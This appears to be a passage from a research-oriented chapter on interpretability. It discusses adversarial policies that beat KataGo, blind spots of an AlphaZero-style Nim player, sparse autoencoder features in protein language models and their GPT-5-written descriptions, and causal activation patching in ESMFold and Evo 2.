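The full Leela engine usually corrects its network's mistakes by searching, but Go programs have a weakness that remains even after a great deal of search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

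The first successful attack caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

When Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against this protected version, it found a deeper weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop, then slowly surrounds and captures the group. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues say that any person who normally plays at KataGo's level would easily save the group, and that even someone with a few months' experience might.

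| KataGo's search per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 simulations | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker loses to human beginners, and training it took only 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to prevent these losses. The researchers took five losing moves from games in which KataGo had used a million simulations and gave it a billion to reconsider each one, but it still chose a losing move every time.

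The attacking program transferred poorly to other Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. People were much more successful at applying its strategy to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several leading programs with the same strategy.

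KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which such an attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000, still by capturing loops. They think that much more training against such attacks might make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

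### What KataGo's activations revealed

Interpretability didn't predict this weakness. An opponent trained to win found it, and Wang and colleagues looked at KataGo's activations only afterwards.

Up to layer 25, KataGo's activations were fairly similar in a position containing a loop and one in which a single changed stone breaks it. In layer 26, a few channels differed strongly. On the position with the loop, the differences between the original KataGo and a version trained to resist the attack were concentrated in the same channels.

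This narrows down where the problem may lie, but it doesn't show what the channels represent or what mistake KataGo makes about loops. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such networks struggle to judge whether looped groups are safe, and that these groups are normally very rare. That is a reasonable account of why training didn't fix the fault, but it comes from knowledge of Go and of training. Researchers could test the channels by copying their values from the position without the loop into the position with it. If KataGo then changed its estimate of who was winning, the channels would at least be part of the cause.

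In the chess studies, too, researchers identified the errors without interpretability tools. Sandmann and colleagues had the answer to every puzzle, and anyone who knows the rules can see a checkmate in one. The tools then helped explain what had gone wrong. Someone looking for unknown faults in KataGo would have had no reason to examine loops in particular, and might have studied ordinary positions for years without finding the problem.

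### Blind spots in Nim

In Nim, researchers can check every move exactly. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Before | After the winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 3 | 0011 | 0011 |
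| 5 | 0101 | 0101 |
| 5 | 0101 | 0101 |
| 9 | 1001 | 0010 |

Before the move, three of the four columns contain an odd number of ones. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, which leaves two there and makes every column even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. In one position, its policy gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, which loses. Its value network correctly rated the result as terrible, but the search still failed to find the winning move after more than 4 million simulations, because it rarely explores moves to which the policy gives almost no probability. The same program played the usual starting position of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters correctly, giving the winning move a 97.9% probability.

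The program got worse as the game got larger. Its value network identified the winning side in about 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six, but did little better than chance with seven. Zhou and Riis explain that hiding one heap in Nim can make the rest of the position useless for judging who is winning, whereas someone who sees half a chessboard and notices an extra queen can make a fair guess. The winner in Nim depends on whether certain totals are odd or even, and neural networks have difficulty learning rules of this kind.

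Two control experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the neural network with a table that stores a separate entry for each position, the policy became about twice as accurate on five heaps. In the second experiment, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which made taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The neural network learned this within ten rounds of training. However, the Nim networks were small and used 50 to 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. Zhou and Riis don't claim to have proved that a larger system would fail.

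Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", who wins from the normal starting position, from an "expert", who finds the best move in every position. A champion can have serious blind spots as long as opponents can't reach them. KataGo looked like an expert until an opponent learned to steer the game towards loops. Leela has similar gaps in chess. In one game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves, and Zhou and Riis found that it still missed it after searching over a million positions.

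Zhou and Riis found the faults in the program's Nim play by comparing its outputs with the known formula. The formula could also provide a strict test for interpretability tools, because it specifies exactly which concept a good player needs. Researchers could probe the network for the odd and even columns in positions that it gets wrong. If the information were missing, the network would never have computed the answer. If the information were present and affected the output, the network would be more like Leela in the forgotten puzzles, where the network contained the right answer but something else determined the move.

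## Sparse features in protein language models

Protein research has no equivalent of the Nim formula or a chess engine to check explanations against. Nobody can read a sequence of several hundred amino acids and see what the protein does, so researchers can't judge a proposed feature by eye the way a chess player can by looking at the board. They have to compare features with what biologists have already recorded.

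Those records have large gaps. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, which collects short functional patterns, had only about 350 motifs in 2025, because finding one takes slow laboratory work. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that fewer than 300,000 of at least a trillion microbial proteins have a curated enzyme classification. When a protein database doesn't list a binding site, the protein may not have one, or nobody may have looked, whereas a program can always determine correctly whether a chess position has a knight on f3.

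### How InterPLM matches features to known biology

Simon and Zou trained an SAE with about 10,000 features on each layer of the small ESM-2. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, including binding sites, structural motifs and domains. (A domain is a section of a protein that folds as a unit and often has its own function.)

Their measure of agreement is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

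F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As with BT4's features, precision is the share of activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of labelled amino acids on which the feature activates. F1 is high only if both are high.

Features are often much narrower than the database's labels, which makes ordinary recall misleading. One of the features activates on two positions in the main domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It had perfect precision on the 45 examples in the test set. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the two positions gave a recall of only 0.011, and

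F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02

By this score, the feature appears almost unrelated to tyrosine recombinases, although it identifies them perfectly. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by domain and precision by amino acid. The feature found all 45 domains, so its recall and F1 both become 1.

Most cases fall in between. Suppose a feature activates on 100 amino acids, 80 of them inside domains of a certain type, and it activates in 30 of the 50 domains of that type. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.69. Simon and Zou require an F1 above 0.5, so they would accept this match if it also held up on a separate set of proteins.

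In the best layer, 2,548 features passed this test, compared with at most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features.) The features covered up to 143 concepts, and the neurons covered 15.

The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, which has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. In the best layer, about 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons. The SAE's wider range of concepts is more impressive than this difference, but the larger number of candidates helps there too. A comparison with an equally large set of random directions would be fairer.

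A feature's label can mislead researchers about what the feature detects, even when the two match well enough to pass the test. In one group, three features matched a type of beta barrel found in proteins called TonB-dependent receptors. One is specific to these receptors and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two respond to beta barrels more generally, but their F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611 are still high enough to count as matches.

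### Descriptions and steering

Across all layers, fewer than 20% of the features have a Swiss-Prot label. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, they gave it 40 proteins that activated the feature to different degrees, along with the proteins' Swiss-Prot annotations. They then used Claude's description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72.

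This check is useful because a description that only sounded good would predict badly. However, the predictions cover only each protein's highest activation, so they don't test whether the description picks out the right amino acids. A feature that marks one position in every kinase (a type of enzyme that attaches phosphate groups) could get the same score as one that marks the whole active region. The predictor also received Swiss-Prot data about the new proteins, which makes the task easier for well-studied proteins than it would be for unfamiliar ones.

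Simon and Zou also steered ESM-2 by changing the values of chosen features. The model's predictions changed in understandable ways, even at amino acids where they had not intervened. This is causal evidence for the features they steered, while the thousands of matches with Swiss-Prot are only correlations.

### Protein families and functions

Two other groups trained SAEs on protein language models at about the same time. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 combines generic features, which appear in many kinds of protein, with features specific to one family of related proteins. They trained linear probes on these features to predict properties such as heat resistance and location in the cell. Each probe's weights show which features help predict the property, so a researcher can start from a biological question instead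 of going through thousands of features.

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also used Claude to label features in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. According to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, Claude added information such as a protein's name, family and related pathways. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* reports that the features mostly represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

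Features that detect protein families can be hard to tell apart from features that represent a property the family shares. Proteins in a family have common ancestry, and usually much of their shape and chemistry in common too. If every member of a family binds zinc, a feature that detects the family will also predict zinc binding, so the label "binds zinc" will seem correct. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test the feature on zinc-binding proteins from other families and on relatives that have lost the ability to bind zinc.

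Family features are also very common. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained SAEs on a language model they had taught to predict protein structures. Most of the features they could label detect a family or domain and activate on a few amino acids in each member. Only about one in a hundred is specific to a kind of amino acid site, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96) or the cysteines that form disulfide bonds (F1 0.75).

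### Random baselines

A researcher who compares thousands of features with hundreds of concepts will find some matches by chance. Random baselines show how many to expect, and two kinds of baseline test different things.

Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, which destroys what the model has learned, and trained a new SAE on the shuffled model. None of the new SAE's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches in the trained model depend on ESM-2's training. But hundreds of the new features were strongly associated with particular amino acids, because even a shuffled model passes on some information about its input. A feature in the trained model that responds to every cysteine is therefore not evidence that the model has learned any biology.

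Lu and colleagues instead kept the trained model and replaced the SAE with an untrained dictionary of the same size. This tests whether SAE training finds better directions than chance. They used annotations for 100,000 proteins, covering 562 concepts about individual amino acids and 8,714 about whole proteins. With so many concepts, even a random direction will often predict one of them fairly well. They therefore labeled a feature with a concept only if it predicted that concept in held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary did.

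| Dictionary | Features labelled | Active-site concepts with their own feature (of 69) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the input from ESMC | 21.3% | 7 |
| SAE on RumiFold | 13.7% | 19 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1.1% | Not reported |

(ESMC, also written ESM-C, is a newer protein language model in the same series as ESM-2. RumiFold takes its activations as input.)

The trained SAE on RumiFold has about twelve times as many labelled features as the untrained dictionary, so chance explains very few of the labels. The table also shows that the share of labelled features can be a misleading score. The SAE on ESMC's activations has more labelled features than the one on RumiFold, mostly family detectors, but it covers fewer active sites, the places where an enzyme's chemistry happens.

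Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, found another reason for caution about benchmarks. When they tested labels that apply to whole proteins, even shuffled data gave a median F1 of about 0.5. A score that high is easy to reach when many of the sampled proteins activate the feature. If half of them do, a label that applies to every protein has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, even though it contains no information about the feature.

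A feature typically activates on only about 1% of a protein's amino acids, so guessing is much less successful for amino acids than for whole proteins. A label that covered every amino acid would have an F1 of about 0.02. InterPLM's threshold of 0.5 is more demanding than the same threshold for whole proteins, because it measures precision per amino acid. Researchers can't compare F1 scores from different studies without knowing what a random match would have scored.

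### Features that match no annotation

Most features remain unlabelled in all of these database comparisons. If ESM-2 encodes biology that people don't know, some of it may be in these features. They may also represent known biology that is missing from the databases, or be artefacts of the SAE.

An incomplete database can lower a perfect feature's score. Suppose a feature marks 100 real binding sites and nothing else, but biologists have recorded only 60 of them. The other 40 count as errors, so precision falls to 0.6 and F1 to 0.75. With only 20 recorded, F1 would be 0.33 and the feature would fail InterPLM's test. Lu and colleagues likewise treat a missing annotation as a negative and describe their label scores as lower bounds.

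Simon and Zou use this problem to find gaps in the database. When a feature that reliably tracks a concept activates on a protein without the matching label, the label may be missing. They also found a group of features that matched no Swiss-Prot concept but all responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Biologists have long known about these enzymes, so the lack of a match did not mean the group represented something new.

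In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) looked for missing labels on a larger scale, using more than 20 annotation sources. They also compared the three-dimensional shapes of the regions where each feature activates. If the region in an unlabelled protein has the same shape as the regions in labelled ones, the label probably applies there too. They found at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a database that classifies domains by shape. The shape comparison makes the evidence for these entries much stronger, because a feature's activation alone could be a model error.

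They then turned to metagenomic proteins, which researchers know only from DNA collected in places such as soil and seawater. Among those without annotations, 615 of the 10,240 features consistently picked out regions of similar shape. This linked at least 8,077 of the proteins to ones biologists have already studied. These links give biologists a place to start with an unfamiliar protein, but they depend on its resemblance to proteins already studied.

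### Describing features by shape

Setlur and colleagues tried to describe features without using database labels. For every amino acid, they calculated 44 numbers describing the surrounding stretch of 21 amino acids, mostly how the chain bends and twists and which parts come close together. For each feature, they then trained a classifier to use these numbers to predict where the feature activates. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the active positions within each protein.

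| Layer | Features linked to local shape | Features linked to position in the chain | Shape-linked features that shape predicts well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 62% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 93% | 79% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 94% | 71% | 1.6% |

The first two columns count statistically significant links. In the last column, "well" means an area under the precision-recall curve above 0.6. Random guessing scores about 0.01 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

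Local shape is a good description of only a few per cent of the features, according to the last column, which is a better guide than statistical significance. Nearly all the features have a significant link to shape, but the test covers so many amino acids that even a weak relationship can be significant. Most features also have a significant link to their position in the chain, and few people would accept position as their meaning.

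Shape is more useful for separating features that share a database label. In layer 4, four features are all accurately labeled "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but on one protein they activate on different parts of that domain: the ends of a helix-rich region, its middle, the connecting sections, and a second helix-rich region.

Setlur and colleagues also removed features from ESM-2 and checked its predictions of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. They tested 200 features on 947 proteins. For a significant proportion of the features, removal shifted the predicted contacts in the aspect of shape associated with the feature more than removing a comparable feature did. These shape descriptions therefore have some causal support, which most database labels lack.

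Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the shapes are AlphaFold's predictions. AlphaFold and ESM-2 both learn from patterns of joint evolution, so they could agree because they share a mistake. The researchers checked a few cases against experimental structures, but a larger check would be more reassuring.

### Evidence from laboratory measurements

Laboratory measurements of what a protein does can provide evidence that a feature is meaningful even when it matches no annotation or familiar shape. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features associated with the temperature at which nanobodies, small antibody fragments, lose their shape. Some features linked to high stability corresponded to known causes, such as disulfide bonds. Others activated on amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising.

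Adams and colleagues treat features that help predict a property but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. This is sensible, because a feature can predict stability without representing a cause of it. For example, if one family of nanobodies is very stable, any feature that activates on that family will predict stability.

A laboratory can separate these cases by replacing the amino acids that the feature marks and measuring stability again. The same approach would work for mutations that destroy a protein's function. If an unlabelled feature repeatedly marked amino acids whose replacement stops the protein working, while similar amino acids nearby could change without harm, the feature would be very hard to dismiss as an artefact. Biologists would have found something important, even if they couldn't yet explain how it works.

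### Recognising artefacts

Dictionary size affects how far features split. *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, from the non-profit research organisation Biohub, gives the example of metal-binding sites, which may share one feature in a small dictionary but have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops in a larger one. Biohub has released SAEs with between 8,192 and 131,072 features for the same layer of ESMC. A strange feature that appears in only one of them may reflect that dictionary more than the model.

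SAE features can also mix concepts, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve. Liu, Lei and colleagues report that this makes protein features hard to interpret reliably, and propose using known meanings to guide the SAE's training. That should produce cleaner features for familiar concepts, but it could make features for unfamiliar ones worse, because the training would favour what people already know.

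Other patterns may be missing from the dictionary altogether. *Weird features in protein LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how similar the activations in a version of ESMC are at every pair of positions in a protein. It concludes that biological language models contain unusual features that SAEs may not capture reliably or completely, so explaining every feature in a dictionary could still leave part of the model unexplained.

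An unlabelled feature would be a good candidate for new biology if it appeared in several independently trained dictionaries, was absent when the model's weights were shuffled, and changed the model's predictions when removed. Pierucci and colleagues set similar criteria for a xeno-representation, but also require that human labels repeatedly fail to describe it. None of the studies here applies all of these tests to a large set of unlabelled features, so the share that represents new biology is unknown. Gujral expects that people could learn new biology from opening up such models "at some point when the models get a lot more powerful", according to MIT News.

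### GPT-5 describes 16,384 features

In May, Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a much more powerful model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The largest version has 6 billion parameters, 750 times as many as the ESM-2 model that Simon and Zou studied. Biohub trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 60 of this version, and AI agents wrote a description of each feature.

In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides about Biohub's paper, Yoo outlines how the agents work. Several copies of GPT-5 look at the Swiss-Prot proteins that activate a feature most strongly, along with their structural elements and recorded functions. They propose a description of the feature, test it on other proteins and revise it, keeping some proteins aside to check that it generalises. The final description includes a summary, examples and where in the protein the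 feature activates.

This is a practical version of Hubinger's amplified overseer, a person helped by AI. A biologist spending half an hour on each would need about four years of full-time work to write 16,384 careful descriptions by hand.

Hu and colleagues report that GPT-5 sorted the most features into structural motifs (3,096), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254). The eleven categories they name contain 16,113 features. If each feature belongs to only one category, 271 remain, so GPT-5 classed at most 1.7% as unknown.

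That is a remarkably complete account of a model with thousands of features, but it fits poorly with the results of Lu and colleagues. They trained an SAE of the same size on the final layer of the same version of ESMC, also with 64 features active at a time, and could label only 21.3% of its features. Part of the gap arises because they used a fixed list of concepts, while GPT-5 could describe anything, including a region with no stable shape or an unusual mix of amino acids, and because the two SAEs were trained on different layers. But GPT-5 may also have written descriptions that were plausible but inaccurate.

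According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the agents map features onto known biology from protein databases. Yet Biohub says that much of the biology in its map of 6.8 billion proteins has never been annotated. If a feature represents something new, agents with this task will tend to describe it as the nearest familiar thing. A confident description like this could do more harm than a blank entry because it would discourage biologists from looking further.

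### Who checks the descriptions

The agents' own tests on held-out proteins should catch descriptions that are plainly wrong. They are less likely to catch a description that confuses a property with the protein family that has it, because held-out proteins from that family will also have the property.

Hu and colleagues used the features to predict what kind of reaction an enzyme carries out. They tested 974 enzymes from 161 classes. Given only which features were active, a simple classifier chose the right class for 78.9% of them, and adding the features' strengths raised this to 85.6%. BLASTp, a standard program that looks for similar known sequences, was right for 80.5%. When the researchers withheld a whole class of enzymes from training, the classifier identified the broader type of reaction 47.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance.

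These results show that the features contain useful information about enzymes. They don't test whether GPT-5's descriptions of the features are accurate, because the classifier doesn't use the descriptions. The study also doesn't compare the features with ESMC's ordinary activations, which may work just as well.

Hu and colleagues find that the descriptions of the most informative features for each type of enzyme fit known chemistry. For hydrolases, which use water to break bonds, the top feature's description mentions the arrangement of amino acids that many of them use to do this. They say that such matches give the approach "face validity", which is a fair term, but the test is weak because the enzymes come from Swiss-Prot and GPT-5 was given Swiss-Prot's functional annotations when it wrote the descriptions. A feature that is most active on hydrolases would probably get a description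 about hydrolases, even if it responded to something else they have in common.

A better test would give the same agents an untrained dictionary without telling them it was untrained. Lu and colleagues could label only 1.1% of such features. If GPT-5 still wrote fluent descriptions for most of them, having a description for every ESMC feature would mean much less. If it usually reported that it could find no pattern, its other descriptions would be more credible. Neither Biohub's public documentation nor Yoo's slides mention such a test.

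Researchers could also have a second model predict which amino acids in a new protein will activate a feature, using only the feature's description. They should choose proteins that have the property but are outside the family, or that are in the family but lack the property. A model from a different developer would be less likely to share GPT-5's mistakes. Biologists could then check a random sample of the descriptions by hand, including the least convincing ones.

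This would still not test descriptions of biology that nobody knows yet. New discoveries would test those better than hiding database entries from GPT-5, because its training data probably included text about the same proteins. Biologists keep working out the functions of obscure proteins, and the descriptions of ESMC's features already exist. When a laboratory identifies a new kind of active site, researchers can look up the features that were active there and check whether GPT-5's descriptions were correct, used a familiar but wrong name, or marked the function as unknown.

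## Causal tests and new findings from folding and genome models

Researchers can test a biology model's predictions on real proteins or patients even if nobody understands how the model reaches them. Experiments might therefore stand in for human judgement when a model can predict things its examiners can't, but testing a prediction on a protein doesn't show how the model reached it. A model could predict the right shape by recognising the protein's family, without using anything about the forces that fold it. Researchers have to change the network's activations to find out what a prediction depends on. They then have to make the corresponding change to the protein and measure the result to find out whether the protein depends on the same thing.

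### How folding models form a hairpin

ESMFold first runs a protein's sequence through ESM-2. The result goes into a "folding trunk" of 48 blocks, and a final module turns the trunk's output into three-dimensional coordinates. The trunk's activations form a sequence representation, with one list of numbers for each amino acid, and a pair representation, with one list for each pair. A protein of 100 amino acids therefore has 10,000 pair lists. Every block updates both representations.

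Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, used activation patching to find where the trunk determines a shape. They worked with alpha helices, in which the chain coils, and beta hairpins, in which it doubles back so two strands lie side by side. They copied the activations for a hairpin in one protein into a region of another protein that normally forms helices, then checked whether the predicted structure had a hairpin there. They also ran the test in reverse.

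Copying both representations in all 48 blocks worked in about 4,000 of 10,000 attempts. For these 4,000 cases, Lu and colleagues copied one representation in one block at a time. Copying the sequence representation worked only in the first eight or so blocks, and its success rate peaked at about 40% in the first block. Copying the pair representation started to work around block 25 and peaked at about 22% near block 35. The best single patch therefore succeeded in only about 16% of the original 10,000 attempts, but the difference between early and late blocks is clear.

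In between, the trunk moves information from the sequence representation to the pair representation. After the researchers patched the sequence representation in the first block, the pair representation came to resemble the hairpin protein's within about ten blocks. When they disabled the pathway from sequence to pairs in those blocks, the resemblance didn't develop, and almost no hairpins formed.

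Electric charge is part of what the trunk passes on. In natural hairpins, positively charged amino acids on one strand often face negatively charged ones on the other, and the attraction helps to hold the strands together. Lu and colleagues calculated a charge direction

**v** = (**s**₊ − **s**₋) / ‖**s**₊ − **s**₋‖

where **s**₊ is the average sequence representation of the positively charged amino acids and **s**₋ that of the negatively charged ones. They added this direction to one helix and subtracted it from its neighbour, as if the two had opposite charges. In early blocks, this made some of the helices turn into hairpins. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart, roughly twice the normal gap between them.

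A linear probe on the pair representation in late blocks predicted the distance between two amino acids with an *r*² of about 0.9. Lu and colleagues used the probe's direction to bring opposite amino acids towards a separation of 5.5 ångströms, typical of a hairpin. This also produced hairpins, mostly when they steered the middle and late blocks.

These results favour the optimists, because part of how ESMFold predicts a protein's shape makes sense to anyone who knows that opposite charges attract. The distance result is less surprising than the charge result, because the final module needs distances to place the atoms, while nobody built charge into the network in the same way.

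It is less clear whether ESMFold has learned any physics. It may have learned only that certain amino acids tend to face each other in hairpins, and steering along the charge direction would have much the same effect either way.

### Agreement between different models

Lu and colleagues found the same two stages in OpenFold, which reproduces the design of AlphaFold 2, and in Boltz-1, which resembles AlphaFold 3. ESMFold takes a single sequence as input, while the other two also receive related sequences. An explanation that fits all three networks is more likely to reflect the task than one that fits only a single network, which may describe an accident of training. Separate runs of AlphaZero, for example, came to prefer different replies in the Ruy Lopez. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict that different networks share features that reflect the task.

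The researchers also tested whether one model could use another's activations. They rescaled and rotated the pair representations of OpenFold and Boltz-1 to match ESMFold's, without using any information about which shapes the proteins form. The fit had an *r*² of about 0.9 for OpenFold and 0.75 for Boltz-1, but close to zero when they shuffled the pairs. They then patched the translated activations into ESMFold. At best, OpenFold's activations produced the intended shape in about 15% of cases and Boltz-1's in about 10%, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own. This is better evidence of a shared representation than finding distances in all three models with separate probes, because the later parts of ESMFold could use the translated activations.

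The three models are not fully independent, though. All of them have a pair representation by design, and training pushes them towards the same real structures. Finding the two stages in SimpleFold, a newer model that Lu and colleagues mention, would be more impressive because it has no pair representation. Like AlphaFold and ESM-2, the three models may also share mistakes.

The patched structures are hard to test experimentally. ESMFold had low confidence in them, and some contained broken chains or atoms that were too close together. The researchers used software to search for amino acid sequences that would fold into these shapes but found none, so a laboratory would have no sequence to synthesize.

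A laboratory test would have to begin with a protein's sequence. Researchers could replace amino acids to put opposite charges on two neighbouring helices, use the model's charge direction to predict which versions should change shape, and then measure their shapes. Lu and colleagues suggest using steering to study a protein on the surface of the influenza virus that changes shape in acidic surroundings because some of its amino acids gain a charge. Standard folding models predict only one of its shapes, but adding the charge inside the model might produce the other, which biologists could compare with the protein's actual shape in acid.

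### A circuit that biochemistry only partly supports

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, tried to map a much larger part of ESMFold's trunk. They trained SAEs on both representations at five of the 48 blocks, and a language model labelled 8,567 of the features. To connect the features into a circuit, they calculated how much each upstream feature *i* contributes to a downstream feature *j*:

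*E*ᵢⱼ = *z*ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂*z*ⱼ(α**z**) / ∂*z*ᵢ dα

Here **z** holds the strengths of all the upstream features. The calculation raises them gradually from zero (α = 0) to their real values (α = 1) and averages feature *j*'s sensitivity to feature *i* over that range. If the average sensitivity is 0.5 and feature *i* has a strength of 4, the edge between them has a weight of 2.

Liu and colleagues then removed upstream features from the running model. In the pair representation, removal changed the downstream feature 1.64 times as much as a control change of the same size and similar direction, and it had the larger effect in 88% of cases. In the sequence representation, the ratio was 1.42, and removal had the larger effect in only 62% of cases. The edges between sequence features are real on average, but many individual ones may not be.

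The paper also reports that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the edges. A program checked this by comparing the labels of each edge's two features with a list of accepted relations; no biochemist examined the edges one by one. For example, an edge from a leucine feature passes if the other label contains a fragment such as "buri", "helix", "core" or "long-range".

| Direction of the edge | Edges checked | Supported | Share of total weight |
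|---|---|---|---|
| Pair to pair | 152 | 79% | 65.2% |
| Sequence to pair | about 170 | 75% | 31.8% |
| Sequence to sequence | 770 | 79% | 2.8% |
| Pair to sequence | about 670 | 63% | 0.2% |

(The approximate counts and the last share are calculated from other figures in the paper.)

The table shows that 73% is a poor measure of how much of the computation makes biochemical sense. About half of the unsupported edges run from pairs back to the sequence, and that direction carries almost none of the weight. But the supported edges from sequence to pairs carry only 66% of that direction's weight, so some of its strongest edges are unsupported.

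The rules are also loose. A sequence feature in the "contact" category passes when matched with any specific kind of pair geometry on the list, so those edges can't fail. Liu and colleagues could measure how loose the rules are by applying them to randomly matched features. If 60% of random pairs passed, a score of 73% would mean very little.

The other 27% probably fail for several reasons. Some edges fail only because the list is incomplete. It contains no relation between a local feature, such as a tight turn, and a contact between distant parts of the chain, so the program rejects every edge of that kind, even though a turn can easily affect which distant parts meet. Other edges may fail because the language model mislabelled a feature or because the edge itself is spurious.

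A few edges between features seem to contradict chemistry. One connects a feature for glycine and histidine to a feature for disulfide bonds, which form between two cysteines. ESMFold may have learned that these amino acids often occur together in certain protein families, which would help predict the bond but not cause it. The edge could also reflect a relation that biochemists don't know about. Before taking that possibility seriously, researchers would want to check that the edge survives ablation and also appears in OpenFold. They could then replace the glycine or histidine in real proteins and check whether the bond still forms.

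Liu and colleagues compared some of their features with real structures. A linear model using the last block's features explained 60% of the variation in how accurately ESMFold had placed each amino acid. The features therefore contain information about where the predictions are right, which would be useful even to someone who couldn't interpret the features. In a set of proteins linked to brain disease, the features were slightly worse at finding active sites (AUROC 0.90) than a simple measure of which amino acids evolution has preserved (0.93).

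### Viral DNA and gene boundaries in Evo 2

DNA is harder to interpret than protein because most of it doesn't code for anything obvious. Brixi and colleagues looked for meaningful features in Evo 2 by comparing DNA that contains a known element with DNA that doesn't. They trained the SAE at layer 26 on a billion DNA letters, half from eukaryotes such as animals and plants and half from bacteria and archaea.

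Several features follow the structure of human genes. The coding parts of a gene, called exons, are separated by introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes a protein. One feature activates on introns, another on the first letters of an exon after an intron, and a third on an exon's last letter. These features also marked exons and introns in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data. This shows that the model hadn't simply memorised the locations, although mammoth genes closely resemble those of living mammals.

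Another feature, number 19746, activates on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also activates on CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of DNA that many bacteria store, between identical repeats, from viruses that have attacked them. To test whether Evo 2 was just recognising viral sequences it had seen before, Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers. The feature still activated, and they conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers in general with viruses.

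This test rules out simple memorisation of the spacers. But the feature also activates after the last repeat, so it may respond to whatever follows a CRISPR repeat. In that case, Evo 2 might have learned that such DNA usually comes from viruses, or the SAE might have combined two unrelated patterns in one feature. Researchers could insert the same scrambled sequence far from any repeat to see whether the repeats are necessary. They could also remove the feature and check whether Evo 2's predictions get worse in both prophages and spacers.

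In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature marked prophages clearly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places. They scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The single feature scored 0.636 after they smoothed its signal. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored about 0.79.

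Remarkably, one feature from an SAE trained without labels did almost as well as the classifier. But the conventional program is still the better choice for biologists who want to find prophages. Someone who had seen only the clearest genomes would also have been too confident in the feature's label.

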